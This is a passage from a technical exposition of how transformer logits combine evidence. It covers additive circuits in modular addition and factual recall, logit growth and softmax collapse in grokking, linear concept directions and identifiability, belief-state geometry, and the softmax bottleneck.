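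The mixture is still the right rule when exactly one of the sources is correct and nobody knows which. It also minimises the average KL divergence from the sources to the combined distribution (*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, 2026).

Statisticians know the mixture as the linear opinion pool. Their logarithmic opinion pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the distributions, and *Softplus Regressions and Convex Polytopes* (2016) notes that it becomes a product of experts when every weight is 1. With weights of one half, two sources at 2:1 stay at 2:1, so summing logits and averaging them are different operations. (Weights that sum to 1 interpolate between two distributions, which the section on geometry covers.)

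A transformer's output always has the form of a product. If the last residual vector is a sum of parts, $h = \sum_c h_c$, then

$$p_y \propto e^{b_y} \prod_c \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde u_y \cdot h_c}{\sigma(h)}\right),$$

and each factor becomes a distribution over tokens once normalised. To produce a mixture, the layers would have to compute each source's probabilities, average them and take logarithms, none of which the final linear map can do. But this is only algebra. It holds for an untrained network and for any way of splitting $h$. Only experiments can tell whether a trained network's parts act like separate sources of evidence.

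### Parallel circuits

Suppose a trained network contains several circuits (groups of components that carry out one computation together). Each circuit uses a different feature of the input to compute log-odds for the answer, and the residual stream adds the results. If each circuit alone assigns odds of about 100:1, or 99%, to the correct answer, two circuits together give 10,000:1 and three give 1,000,000:1. The loss is close to one divided by the odds, so it is about 0.0001 with two circuits and 0.000001 with three. Removing one of the three therefore multiplies the loss by 100. If each circuit instead handled its own share of the inputs, removing one would add errors only on that share.

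The loss falls a hundredfold with each added circuit only if every circuit favours the right answer on every input. If each circuit is instead wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then two circuits disagree on about 2% of inputs, and those inputs account for most of the average loss. The average loss is then about 0.056 with one circuit, 0.015 with two and 0.0017 with three.

No theorem guarantees that networks work this way. Features can interact, and one circuit's output can be another's input. This account is a hypothesis about particular networks, and researchers have examined two cases closely.

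### Modular addition

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours: the answer is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and worked out how it found the answers. The model had no LayerNorm, so its logits were exactly linear in the last residual vector. For each candidate answer $c$, the logit was approximately

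$$z_c(a,b) \approx \sum_{k \in \{14,35,41,42,52\}} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right).$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, but a single cosine can also be close to 1 at a wrong answer. For an answer that is off by 8, the term with $k=14$ is 0.998, which hardly separates it from the correct answer, but the term with $k=35$ is −0.990. If all five weights were 1, the terms would sum to 1.40 for this wrong answer and 5 for the correct one.

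With fitted weights, the formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the model's logits with the formula's lowered the test loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$. When the loss is this small, a fivefold drop requires a rise of only about 1.6 in the log-odds of the correct answer. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

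The additive form also let Nanda and colleagues follow the circuit through training. The model fitted its training pairs early but answered unseen pairs well only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay in generalisation that researchers call grokking. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the logit terms for the five frequencies, the loss on all pairs began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did. The improvement in test accuracy looked sudden, but it had been building up gradually in those terms.

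The original model appeared to compute the cosines by adding angles on a circle, but later researchers found networks that instead average the two inputs' positions on the circle. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied networks of one to four layers and argued that both procedures carry out the same scheme, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates.

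The revised account keeps the sum of cosines. McCracken and colleagues model the logits as such a sum, with randomly chosen frequencies. They prove that for modulus $n$, a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to make the correct logit exceed every other, with high probability, by a margin that also grows like $\log n$. After the softmax, the probability of the wrong answers shrinks as a power of $n$.

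These cosines are not much like independent forecasters, however. Each is an exact function of the answer, and because 113 is prime, a cosine of any single frequency peaks only at the correct answer. Adding more frequencies widens the margin over the wrong answers but supplies no missing information. Modular addition is therefore good evidence that a network can build its answer by summing partial scores, but weaker evidence that each score is a log-odds in the Bayesian sense.

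### Factual recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked for additive mechanisms in a real language model, Pythia-2.8b. They used 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured how much each component contributed directly to the logits, a method called direct logit attribution that a later section examines. They found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads are attention heads that read from the subject. For the Colosseum they raise tokens such as "Italy" and "Rome", and they often do so whatever the question is.
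- Relation heads read from the words that pose the question and raise many possible answers, here the names of countries.
- Mixed heads read from both places.
- The MLP layers, which process each position separately, raise many answers of the requested kind at the final position.

All four mechanisms add to the logit for "Italy". Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct token's centred logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, leaving out several components that lowered it. Removing one mechanism's direct contribution raised the loss in every case reported. Removing the relation heads' contribution raised the loss on the country prompts by 710% from 0.51, but raised it by only 11% on prompts about a food's main nutrient.

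Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the softmax limits the downside of this strategy. Stray support for "Rome" or "Spain" has little effect on the output as long as the total for "Italy" is far enough ahead, because exponentiation leaves the other tokens with a small share of the probability. If they are right, the same saturation that makes logit changes hard for researchers to see in the probabilities also allows a model to use crude, overlapping mechanisms.

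Direct contributions to a logit add by construction, up to the normalisation scale. The finding here is that the parts differ in kind and mostly can't produce the answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues built this into their definition, which excludes a model that merely adds two identical components to become more confident.

They also found the separation less clean in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. One relation head raised the logit for "basketball" when the subject was Michael Jordan and for "soccer" when it was David Beckham, although it read only from the words of the question. It could do this because information about the player had already moved to those words. When they blocked that movement, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player.

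A model can also learn one source of evidence before another. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), a small model trained on invented facts first learned which answers fit the relation. Each relation had eight possible answers, and the model's loss stayed near $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ for a while, falling to zero only after the model began to use the subject. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) presents additive mechanisms as a refinement of the standard account, in which attention retrieves an answer from information gathered at the subject's last token.

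A stricter test of whether effects add is to use effects that might not. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) uses prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer depends on the year. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it finds that information about the year reaches the final position by two routes, one through the subject's tokens and one direct. Both routes pass through nonlinear layers, and one could easily have weakened or duplicated the other.

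Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year except along chosen routes and measured the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer for another year. In three models, the gains from opening each route alone summed to within 5% of the gain from opening both. In the fourth, the sum was 7% lower, a statistically significant difference. The two routes together accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect. The test covers only English, one prompt format and questions that the models answered correctly, but of the three, it is the best evidence that separate computations can add in the logits even when this is not guaranteed.

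### When the sources overlap

Both routes in that experiment read the same year, so they aren't independent evidence. If two sources each give odds of 2:1 but are copies of each other, the combined odds are still 2:1 under Bayes' rule, and adding their log-odds counts the same evidence twice.

Partial overlap calls for a partial discount. Suppose that two equally reliable sources are measurements with Gaussian noise, that their errors have correlation $\rho$, and that the prior is even. Then

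$$\ell_{AB} = \frac{\ell_A + \ell_B}{1+\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, two sources that each give odds of 2:1 combine to odds of about 2.5:1, a probability of 0.72. The combined log-odds are still a sum of the sources' log-odds, but with smaller weights.

Sources of evidence often overlap in real text. For example, a sentence that mentions the Colosseum often mentions Rome as well. Training can correct for this overlap, because the loss depends only on the total and gradient descent can shrink each contribution until the total is about right. Addition can therefore still work when sources are correlated, but one component's contribution can't be read as the log-odds that its information would justify alone, since the component may have learned a smaller contribution. A fixed reduction fails when the overlap changes from one text to another, and the network then needs an interaction between the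 sources.

### Logits that grow without new evidence

The other objection concerns the size of the logits. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate addition with a classifier that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtracts 1.5. The number 12 gets log-odds of 0.5, or a probability of 0.62, and 9 gets log-odds of −0.5, or a probability of 0.38. Multiplying the log-odds by 10 changes these probabilities to 0.993 and 0.007. The classifier still uses the same two facts and makes the same decisions, but its loss is much lower.

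The same thing happens in any softmax classifier that gets every training example right. If all logits are multiplied by $s$, the derivative of the loss on one example at $s=1$ is

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y .$$

The first term is a weighted average of the logits. When the correct token has the largest logit, that average is smaller than $z_y$, so the derivative is negative and scaling up the logits always lowers the loss. In the earlier four-token example, if A is correct, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.149 to 0.019.

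*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) showed that this happens in practice. The researchers trained small networks on modular arithmetic without weight decay, which normally shrinks all weights slightly at each step. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates pointed increasingly in the direction of the existing weights, which mostly enlarges the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9.

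Eventually the correct logit's lead grows so large that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the token's probability to exactly 1. The loss is then 0, and the correct token's logit receives no gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their experiments, generalisation stopped when collapse began. Collapse began later with 64-bit numbers and earlier with 16-bit ones.

Two remedies supported this explanation. One replaces the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits and approaches zero more slowly for negative ones. Networks using this function grokked without weight decay, even as their weights grew. The other removes the part of each update that lies along the current weights. Networks trained this way generalised without the long delay, in one case within 400 steps.

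Prieto and colleagues showed that networks can grok without weight decay, and that one of its roles is to stop the logits from growing. Nanda and colleagues had earlier concluded that weight decay or some other regularisation was necessary, because their networks did not grok without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a related explanation, which may well be true, that weight decay favours the generalising circuit because that circuit is more efficient than the memorising one.

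Their networks were small and their tasks had exact answers. In ordinary text, several continuations are often possible, so scaling up the logits raises the loss whenever a less likely token occurs. The best overall scale is therefore finite. At that scale, the derivative above averages zero, so the logit of the token that occurs equals, on average, the logit expected under the model's own probabilities. This condition fixes the scale over a whole body of text, but individual predictions can still be overconfident or underconfident. A logit difference of 10 therefore needn't reflect twice as much evidence as a difference of 5, especially when the two come from different models or different stages of training.

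## Concepts as directions in log-odds

The softmax hides some linear structure, but it also creates some. Write $x$ for the normalised activation. Since a logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, any two tokens satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_y}{p_{y'}} = (u_y - u_{y'})\cdot x .$$

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" therefore depend only on how far $x$ extends in one fixed direction, $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$.

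This holds for any network with such a last layer, even an untrained one, and for any two tokens, even unrelated ones like "queen" and "seventeen". It therefore doesn't show that the model has a direction for gender. A gender direction would require many word pairs that differ in gender to share a direction, so that $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$ is parallel to $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations.

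### Counterfactual word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. Gender, for example, corresponds to a set of counterfactual pairs: "man" and "woman", "king" and "queen", and so on. The concept has a direction $v$ if every pair $(y_0, y_1)$ satisfies

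$$u_{y_1} - u_{y_0} = \alpha\, v, \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

The length $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair, but the direction may not. Taking the dot product with $x$ gives

$$\log\frac{p_{y_1}}{p_{y_0}} = \alpha\, v\cdot x .$$

One number, $v \cdot x$, then predicts the choice within every pair. If $v \cdot x$ is 1.5 after some text, and $\alpha$ is 2 for the pair "king" and "queen" but 1 for the pair "man" and "woman", the odds are about 20:1 for "queen" over "king" and 4.5:1 for "woman" over "man".

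A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, also produces log-odds that are linear in $x$. But a probe picks up correlations in its training data. If the French texts in the data were mostly about men, a probe for French would partly measure gender. A direction derived from word pairs avoids this problem.

Adding a vector $s$ to $x$ changes the gender log-odds in proportion to $s \cdot v_{\text{gender}}$ and the language log-odds in proportion to $s \cdot v_{\text{language}}$. To raise the gender log-odds without changing the language log-odds, $s$ must have a positive dot product with $v_{\text{gender}}$ and a dot product of zero with $v_{\text{language}}$. Adding $v_{\text{gender}}$ itself usually changes the language log-odds too, because $v_{\text{gender}} \cdot v_{\text{language}}$ needn't be zero.

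### The causal inner product

Even the angle between two concept directions is partly arbitrary. Suppose that in a two-dimensional model the gender direction is $(1, 1)$ and the language direction is $(1, -1)$, which are at right angles. If we double the second entry of $x$, by changing the gain and offset of the final normalisation, and halve the second entry of every unembedding row, every logit stays the same. But the two directions become $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

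More generally, Park and colleagues point out that for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing each $u_y$ by $A u_y$ and $x$ by $A^{-\top} x$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to expect the ordinary angles to mean anything. (They treat $x$ as a free vector. In a real transformer, the final normalisation limits which matrices are possible.)

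One can therefore choose an inner product that suits the concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once. A causal inner product $\langle v, w\rangle_C = v^\top M w$ makes the directions of all causally separable concepts orthogonal. It also makes it possible to steer gender without affecting language, because the vector $s = M v_{\text{gender}}$ has a dot product of zero with $v_{\text{language}}$.

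Finding $M$ directly would require the directions of a huge number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its values for separable concepts are uncorrelated: learning that the word is French reveals little about its gender. This narrows $M$ to a family with as many free parameters as the activation has dimensions. From that family they take the simplest member, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, and acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring it. One advantage is that it gives the same angles in all the equivalent models above. Replacing $u_y$ by $A u_y$ changes the covariance $\Sigma$ to $A \Sigma A^\top$, and the two changes cancel:

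$$(Av)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (Aw) = v^\top \Sigma^{-1} w .$$

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and translations between languages. For each word pair representing a concept, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the left-out pair aligned with it. The pairs aligned much better than random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

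The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. In the steering test, adding the gender vector to the activation after "Long live the" raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed the log-odds of "King" against "king". At the largest steering strength, "queen" was the most likely next word and "king" was no longer in the top five.

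Most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, apart from groups of related concepts such as verb forms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critically examines this paper and a follow-up, found the predicted geometry practically everywhere, including where it should not occur. That is unsurprising in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016. The alignment of left-out word pairs and the steering results are much less likely to occur by chance.

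The definition also covers only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no matching word pairs, and that a single pair can fit several concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves out features such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite. A follow-up by Park and others, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the definition to categories such as "is an animal" and estimates vectors for more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) starts from a probe instead of word pairs and uses it for dual steering, which the section on geometry covers.

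### Why training favours shared directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of text to explain why word pairs share directions. In this model, each combination of yes-or-no concepts gives a different next token. The text so far settles some concepts and leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open.

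One explanation relies on the log-odds. Suppose gender is independent of all other concepts, and let $k$ be the log-odds of female against male. A model that has learned this should have the same gender log-odds for every word pair whenever the text leaves gender open:

$$(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})\cdot x = (u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}})\cdot x = k .$$

If this holds for all such texts, the two difference vectors must be equal in the subspace that those texts' activations span. But if the two genders are equally common, $k$ is zero and both vectors are zero in that subspace, so the theorem provides no direction for gender. It also leaves out texts that settle the gender, where the true log-odds are infinite and a gender direction matters most.

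Jiang and colleagues' other explanation concerns exactly those texts. Let $x_F$ be the activation after a text that settles the gender as female, and $x_M$ the activation after one that settles it as male. For one word pair with difference vector $v$, training has to make $v \cdot x_F$ very large and $v \cdot x_M$ very negative. They represent this by the loss

$$e^{-v\cdot x_F} + e^{\,v\cdot x_M} .$$

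The loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening $v$. If $x_F$ and $x_M$ stay fixed, the direction of $v$ converges to the one that separates them with the widest margin. That direction depends only on $x_F$ and $x_M$, which are the same for every word pair, so the difference vectors of all the pairs end up parallel, whatever their initial values. The shared direction results from the unlimited growth of logits, which stopped generalisation in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues.

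If training also changes the activations, the difference $x_F - x_M$ converges to the same direction as $v$, provided that all the vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length. These results cover only a small part of the training problem, because the loss is a simplification of cross-entropy and the activations are free vectors instead of the outputs of a network.

Simulations suggest that the result doesn't depend on most of these simplifications. Jiang and colleagues generated random dependencies among 3 to 7 concepts and trained vectors with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, both among the unembeddings and among the activations, and it was equally high between the two kinds of vector. Constant log-odds can't explain this, because the concepts were not independent. Concepts were still represented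 reasonably linearly when the researchers left out some contexts, reduced the number of dimensions or used a different optimiser.

A test on LLaMA-2 compared activations for the same sentences in French and Spanish. The average difference between the activations aligned better with word-pair directions for related language changes than with directions for unrelated concepts, although the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Some of this alignment must occur in any model that predicts the right language. The logits of Spanish words relative to French words must be higher after Spanish text than after French text, so the difference between the activations must have a positive dot product with the differences between the unembeddings. The experiment is therefore consistent with the gradient-descent explanation but gives it little independent support.

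### Models with the same predictions

A concept direction could still be specific to one training run. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models with $d$-dimensional activations give exactly the same probabilities after every text, a single linear map relates the two models' activations, under a condition that large vocabularies easily meet.

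The proof uses only log-odds. Mark the second model's vectors with a star. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for any two tokens and any text,

$$(u_y - u_{y'})\cdot x = (u^*_y - u^*_{y'})\cdot x^* .$$

Choose $d$ pairs of tokens and make their difference vectors the rows of two square matrices, $D$ and $D^*$. The $d$ equations become $Dx = D^*x^*$. If both matrices are invertible, then

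$$x = D^{-1}D^*\,x^* ,$$

and the matrix $D^{-1}D^*$ is the same for every text. The requirement that such pairs exist is called the diversity condition. It needs at least $d+1$ tokens, while GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a couple of thousand dimensions.

The theorem covers GPT-2, GPT-3, many image classifiers and other models with a softmax over dot products. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained networks came closer to being linearly related as the amount of data, network size and length of training increased.

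An invertible linear map between two models' activations keeps parallel directions parallel and turns a linear probe for one model into a linear probe for the other, but it can change lengths and ordinary angles. Whether the models share "the same" linear structure therefore depends on which transformations we treat as harmless. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues for this reason that the hypothesis is a family of different claims.

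Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, dropped the diversity condition and the requirement that both models have the same number of dimensions. Suppose the activations have three dimensions, but all differences between unembedding rows lie in a plane. The part of the activation perpendicular to the plane has no effect on the probabilities, so it could be any function of the text, however nonlinear. If two models make the same predictions, only the parts of their activations that affect the probabilities must be linearly related. These parts have the same number of dimensions in both models, equal to the rank of the matrix of logit differences, which the next section discusses.

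Within those parts, the difference vectors of two word pairs are parallel exactly when their log-odds are proportional after every text:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy})}{p(\text{easiest})} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky})}{p(\text{luckiest})} .$$

Parallel directions thus come from regularities in the probabilities, not from the concept a person reads into them. Real text can satisfy the equation only approximately. For instance, after "take it", "easy" is far more likely than "easiest", but "lucky" is not far more likely than "luckiest".

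Suppose someone appends "Is the text written in English?" to a text. A model represents this question linearly if, in the directions relevant to the reply, its activation after the question is a fixed linear function, plus a constant, of its activation before the question. A linear probe on the earlier activation can then predict the log-odds of "yes" against "no". In *All or None*, Marconato and colleagues prove that either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do, as long as the property uses only the parts of the activation that affect the probabilities.

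In practice, no two separately trained models have exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations. In a small example that illustrates their argument, one model has four tokens, A, B, C and D, whose unembedding rows have length $\rho$ and point right, up, left and down. Each of four texts has an activation of length 1 that points in the direction of its correct token. A second model is the same except that the rows for B and C are swapped, and so are the activations of their texts.

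No linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The texts for A and C have opposite activations in the first model, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second model these activations are at right angles. Yet the KL divergence between the two models' predictions is only 0.033 at $\rho = 5$ and 0.00045 at $\rho = 10$. The log-odds of B against C after A's text are $\rho$ in one model and $-\rho$ in the other. This disagreement grows with $\rho$, but it adds little to the KL divergence because both tokens become so unlikely.

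The loss of both models also approaches zero as $\rho$ grows, so a near-zero loss doesn't guarantee similar activations either. Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences between some image classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then defined another distance between models, based on how log-probability differences vary across inputs and outputs, and proved that models separated by a small distance have nearly linearly related activations. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar activations.

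Language models may be less prone to this problem than image classifiers, since several tokens are usually plausible and training determines the log-odds among them. But most of the vocabulary is still very unlikely after any given text.

### Beliefs on the probability scale

The results so far favour log-odds as the scale on which to look for linear structure. A simple guessing problem shows why this can't be the whole story. A hidden state is either 1 or 2. In state 1 the next token is A with probability 0.9, and in state 2 with probability 0.1. If $b$ is an observer's probability for state 1, then

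$$p(A) = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b) = 0.1 + 0.8\,b .$$

The next-token probability is linear in the belief $b$, but its log-odds are not. At $b = 0.5$, 0.75 and 1, the log-odds of A against the other token are 0, 0.85 and 2.20, so the second increase is about 1.6 times the first.

The evidence adds up on yet another scale. If the hidden state never changes and the observer starts at $b = 0.5$, repeated observations of A give:

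| Number of As seen | Belief $b$ | Log-odds of the belief | Probability that the next token is A | Log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 2.20 | 0.820 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 4.39 | 0.890 | 2.09 |

By Bayes' rule, each A adds 2.20 to the log-odds of the belief. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses this scale and defines a "belief unit" as the log-odds of a hidden context. The last layer must produce the log-odds in the right-hand column. A one-dimensional activation couldn't be linear in $b$ and also produce the correct logits. With two dimensions, one could represent $b$ and the other the log-odds of A. The activations would then lie on a curve, and each quantity would have a linear readout.

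Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs in small trained transformers. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, processes that move randomly between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Let $\eta$ be a row vector with the observer's probability for each state, and let $T^{(y)}$ contain the probabilities of emitting token $y$ while moving from one state to another. After seeing $y$, the observer's belief becomes

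$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(y)}}{\eta\,T^{(y)}\mathbf{1}} .$$

The denominator is the probability of $y$ before the observer saw it, and it is linear in $\eta$, as in the two-state example.

The Mess3 process has three states and three tokens. An observer's beliefs about the state are points in a triangle, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the 64-dimensional final residual vector to the correct belief, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004 before the final LayerNorm and 0.0003 after it. The pattern emerged gradually during training and persisted when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

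A good linear fit doesn't by itself establish that the network uses the probability scale. In the two-state example, if beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight line fitted to the log-odds of the next token predicts the belief with an $R^2$ of about 0.99. The mean squared error is about 0.0007, close to the errors for Mess3. The logistic curve is nearly straight between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so the two scales are hard to tell apart unless the process produces more extreme probabilities. (The numbers for Mess3 itself could differ, since it has other beliefs and more tokens.)

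The RRXOR process provides stronger evidence that the network tracks beliefs, because the network keeps distinctions between them that it needs only for later predictions. In RRXOR, two random bits precede a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where the sequence started can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the last, but they could from the activations of all layers combined. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the correct ones with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

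The exact results about log-odds hold only at the last layer, where one linear map connects the normalised activation to the logits. Earlier activations pass through further nonlinear layers, so a direction there needn't correspond to any token's log-odds. Park, Choe and Veitch explicitly leave intermediate layers aside, and the identifiability theorems compare only the vectors that the unembedding multiplies. A network can store a belief on the probability scale in its middle layers and convert it into logits later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of transformers that model interacting agents, describes a finding of this kind for random walks, in which trained transformers first computed a summary of the past sufficient for prediction, and then the predictive distribution.

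Good prediction also does not require a linear representation of beliefs at any layer. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without one. The linear pattern is therefore an observation about what training tends to produce. The processes in their own experiments had only 3 to 5 states and 2 or 3 tokens, and they did not test whether the networks compute the beliefs by Bayesian updating.

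*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extended the work to open large language models by placing sequences from hidden Markov models in the prompt. A linear readout recovered the beliefs, and interventions on the belief representation changed the next-token predictions. But next-token probabilities are linear in the belief, so the interventions may have worked by changing only the part of the representation that encodes the next token.

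For ordinary text, nobody knows the correct hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for belief-like shapes using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a few directions from a large learned set. Even a clear triangle would be hard to interpret as a belief, because there are no correct probabilities to compare its points with.

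## How much structure the logits carry

A researcher can also look for linear structure in a model's outputs without opening the model. Some of this structure follows from the width of the residual stream. Let the normalised activation $x$ have $d$ dimensions, and let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the activations after many different texts. The logits for all these texts form the matrix

$$Z = X\,W_U^\top ,$$

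with one row per text and one column per token. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. The rank of $Z$ can't exceed $d$, however many texts and tokens there are. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, at most 4,096 texts are therefore enough to express the logits after any other text as a weighted sum.

### The softmax bottleneck

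*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named this limit on the rank of the logits and worked out its consequences. Log-probabilities have almost the same limit, because computing them subtracts one number, the log-normaliser, from every logit in a row, which changes the rank by at most 1. The limit doesn't apply to probabilities, because the softmax exponentiates each entry separately, which can raise the rank as far as the size of the matrix allows.

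For example, suppose that a model has one-dimensional activations and three tokens with unembeddings 0, $\log 2$ and $2\log 2$. After three texts with activations 0, 1 and 2, the logits and probabilities are

$$Z = \log 2\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&2\\0&2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&1/3&1/3\\1/7&2/7&4/7\\1/21&4/21&16/21\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row of $Z$ is a multiple of $(0,1,2)$, so $Z$ has rank 1. No row of $P$ is a weighted sum of the other two, so $P$ has rank 3. The log-probabilities have rank 2. With $n$ different one-dimensional activations and $n$ different one-dimensional unembeddings, $P$ has rank $n$.

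The low rank of the logits also restricts what the model can predict. In this example the middle token's probability is always the geometric mean of the other two, so it can never be the single most likely token.

Yang and colleagues proved that a model of width $d$ can match the true next-token distribution after every text only if the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank at most $d+1$. They suspected that the rank for real language is far higher than the widths used at the time, which were a few hundred, because the next token depends on context in many subtle ways. For example, "north" often precedes "Korea" in international news but rarely does in a textbook on American history. Nobody can check this directly, because the true distribution is unknown. Exact rank is also fragile, since tiny random changes to a matrix's entries usually give it full rank.

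Their remedy was to compute several softmax distributions from each text and average the probabilities. The log-probabilities of such a mixture can have any rank. Averaging the logits wouldn't help, because a weighted average of $d$-dimensional activations is another $d$-dimensional activation. On Penn Treebank, a small standard benchmark, the mixture lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 57.3 to 54.44 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement fits the idea that the bottleneck was limiting accuracy, but the mixture could also have helped for another reason, such as its built-in assumption that something like a topic is chosen before the next word.

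The bottleneck restricts the most likely token much less. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to make any token the most likely one and to match its probability as closely as desired. For example, if the unembedding rows are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, an activation pointing at one of them gives that token the largest logit, and a longer activation makes it more probable. With eight tokens, its probability is 0.90 for an activation of length 10 and 0.994 for length 20. (The final normalisation fixes the length of $x$, but the model can still vary the length within these two dimensions by putting the remainder in a third dimension that the unembedding ignores.) The eight activations that each point at a different row give a logit matrix of rank 2 but a probability matrix close to the identity, which has rank 8.

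This model has less freedom over the other tokens, because the favoured token's neighbours on the circle always rank just below it. In wide models that restriction may be mild. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Basri and Jacobs that, for reasonable values of $k$, the rank limit doesn't restrict the logits of the $k$ most likely tokens. But *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) says this bottleneck partly limits expressivity in practice. Both papers can be right if the errors it causes fall mainly on unlikely tokens.

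Outsiders have used the rank limit to infer the width of production models from their outputs. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) cites these attacks.

### Predictions several tokens ahead

Golowich and colleagues asked whether the logit matrix still has low rank when it covers more than the next token. In their extended logit matrix, each row belongs to a history $h$, and each column belongs to a future $f$ paired with a next token $z$. Each entry is the centred logit of $z$ after $h$ followed by $f$. If $h$ is "The Colosseum stands in", $f$ is "the centre of" and $z$ is "Rome", the entry is the centred logit of "Rome" after "The Colosseum stands in the centre of".

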